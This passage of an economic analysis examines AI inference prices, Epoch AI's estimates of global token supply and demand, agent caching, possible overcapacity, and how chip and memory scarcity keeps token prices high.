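| Large model | Price per million tokens | Cheaper model | Price per million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | $150 (output) | GPT-4o | $10 (output) | 15 |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | $30 (output) | GPT-5.4 mini | about $4 (output) | about 7.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | $10 (input) | Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 (input) | 2 |

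The lower prices fit the idea that larger scale-up domains have made big models cheaper to serve at a useful speed. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models. GPT-5.5 may have fewer active parameters than GPT-4.5, and the ratio for Mythos 5 looks small because Opus 4.6 is itself a large model.

Better chips also would not have protected GPT-4.5 from competition with smaller models. Those trained with more reinforcement learning soon did better on many tasks, so few customers had a reason to pay 15 times as much for GPT-4.5. A very large model has to stay ahead of cheaper ones long enough to earn back its cost.

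Prices are a poor guide to costs. Epoch AI guesses that half of what OpenAI charges is gross margin, and that Moonshot AI sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost at $4 per million output tokens. If both guesses are right, GPT-5.5 costs OpenAI about $15 per million output tokens, almost four times as much as Kimi costs Moonshot. If OpenAI's margin were 70 percent, its cost would be $9, a little more than twice as much. A company can also sell at a loss while investors cover the difference, so a low price is weak evidence that the hardware is cheap to run.

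### The world's supply of tokens

The price of a large model also depends on how many customers compete for the chips that run it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

| Prompt and answer | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
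| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 tokens | 500 million |

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold per year for a fixed model and context length. The world's total memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1-fold per year, so arithmetic becomes the limit in the long run.

Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold per year, based on the number Google processes and an outside estimate for all providers. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens would be needed if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens each per day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 of tokens per day, which would buy about 25 million from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, the engineers would together need between 200 million and 4 billion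 output tokens per second. Today's Blackwell chips could supply that for short prompts, but would struggle with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison has serious weaknesses. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models processing these tokens are. If customers are moving to smaller models, processing ten times as many tokens takes less than ten times the capacity. Several providers also changed their prices during the period, which affects how much people use the models.

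Raw token counts overstate the demand for computation when much of the text is cached. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of what agents process is text they have already read. Caching it avoids most of the prefill computation but adds to the demand for memory.

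Supply may also be growing faster than the May estimate. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines chip sales with a new performance index for agent workloads and finds that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even 4.6-fold growth would be less than half the apparent growth in demand.

Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (October 2026) raises the opposite possibility, that there will be too much capacity. It estimates how many GB300-class chips could be made with the HBM projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. According to Epoch AI, these chips could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once with the best current models. Because agents can work around the clock, they would supply as many working hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips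 could run about 1.9 billion agents, or 11 to 58 times as many.

Li and Bye then calculated that this capacity would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion per year if only 20 percent of it served paying customers at current prices. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold per year. Unless demand grows even faster, companies will have to cut prices or leave chips idle. Delays in building data centers could postpone the problem.

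### How scarcity keeps prices up

While capacity is short, the price of a token depends on what customers will pay for it, and lower production costs mainly increase someone's profit. Suppose a provider produces a million tokens for $1 and sells them for $2. Over the next year, better chips cut the cost by a third, to 67 cents, capacity grows 3.4-fold, and demand at the old price grows tenfold. The price then has to rise enough to reduce demand by a factor of 2.9. If each 1 percent price increase reduces purchases by about 1 percent, the price has to rise to $5.90. If customers are twice as sensitive to price, it rises to $3.40.

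In practice, providers don't freely raise prices during a shortage. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Customers can also switch to smaller models, so the price of a given level of capability can keep falling.

New supply takes time. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon already used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced chip packaging in 2025, measured by value. Some of the profit from scarcity goes to memory makers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that HBM made up 63 percent of AI chip component costs, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

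If supply catches up with demand, prices could fall far even without better chips. Renting a B200 in late November 2026 cost about five times as much per hour as owning a GB200, so ending the shortage could save renters more than moving from Blackwell to Rubin does at ordinary speeds.
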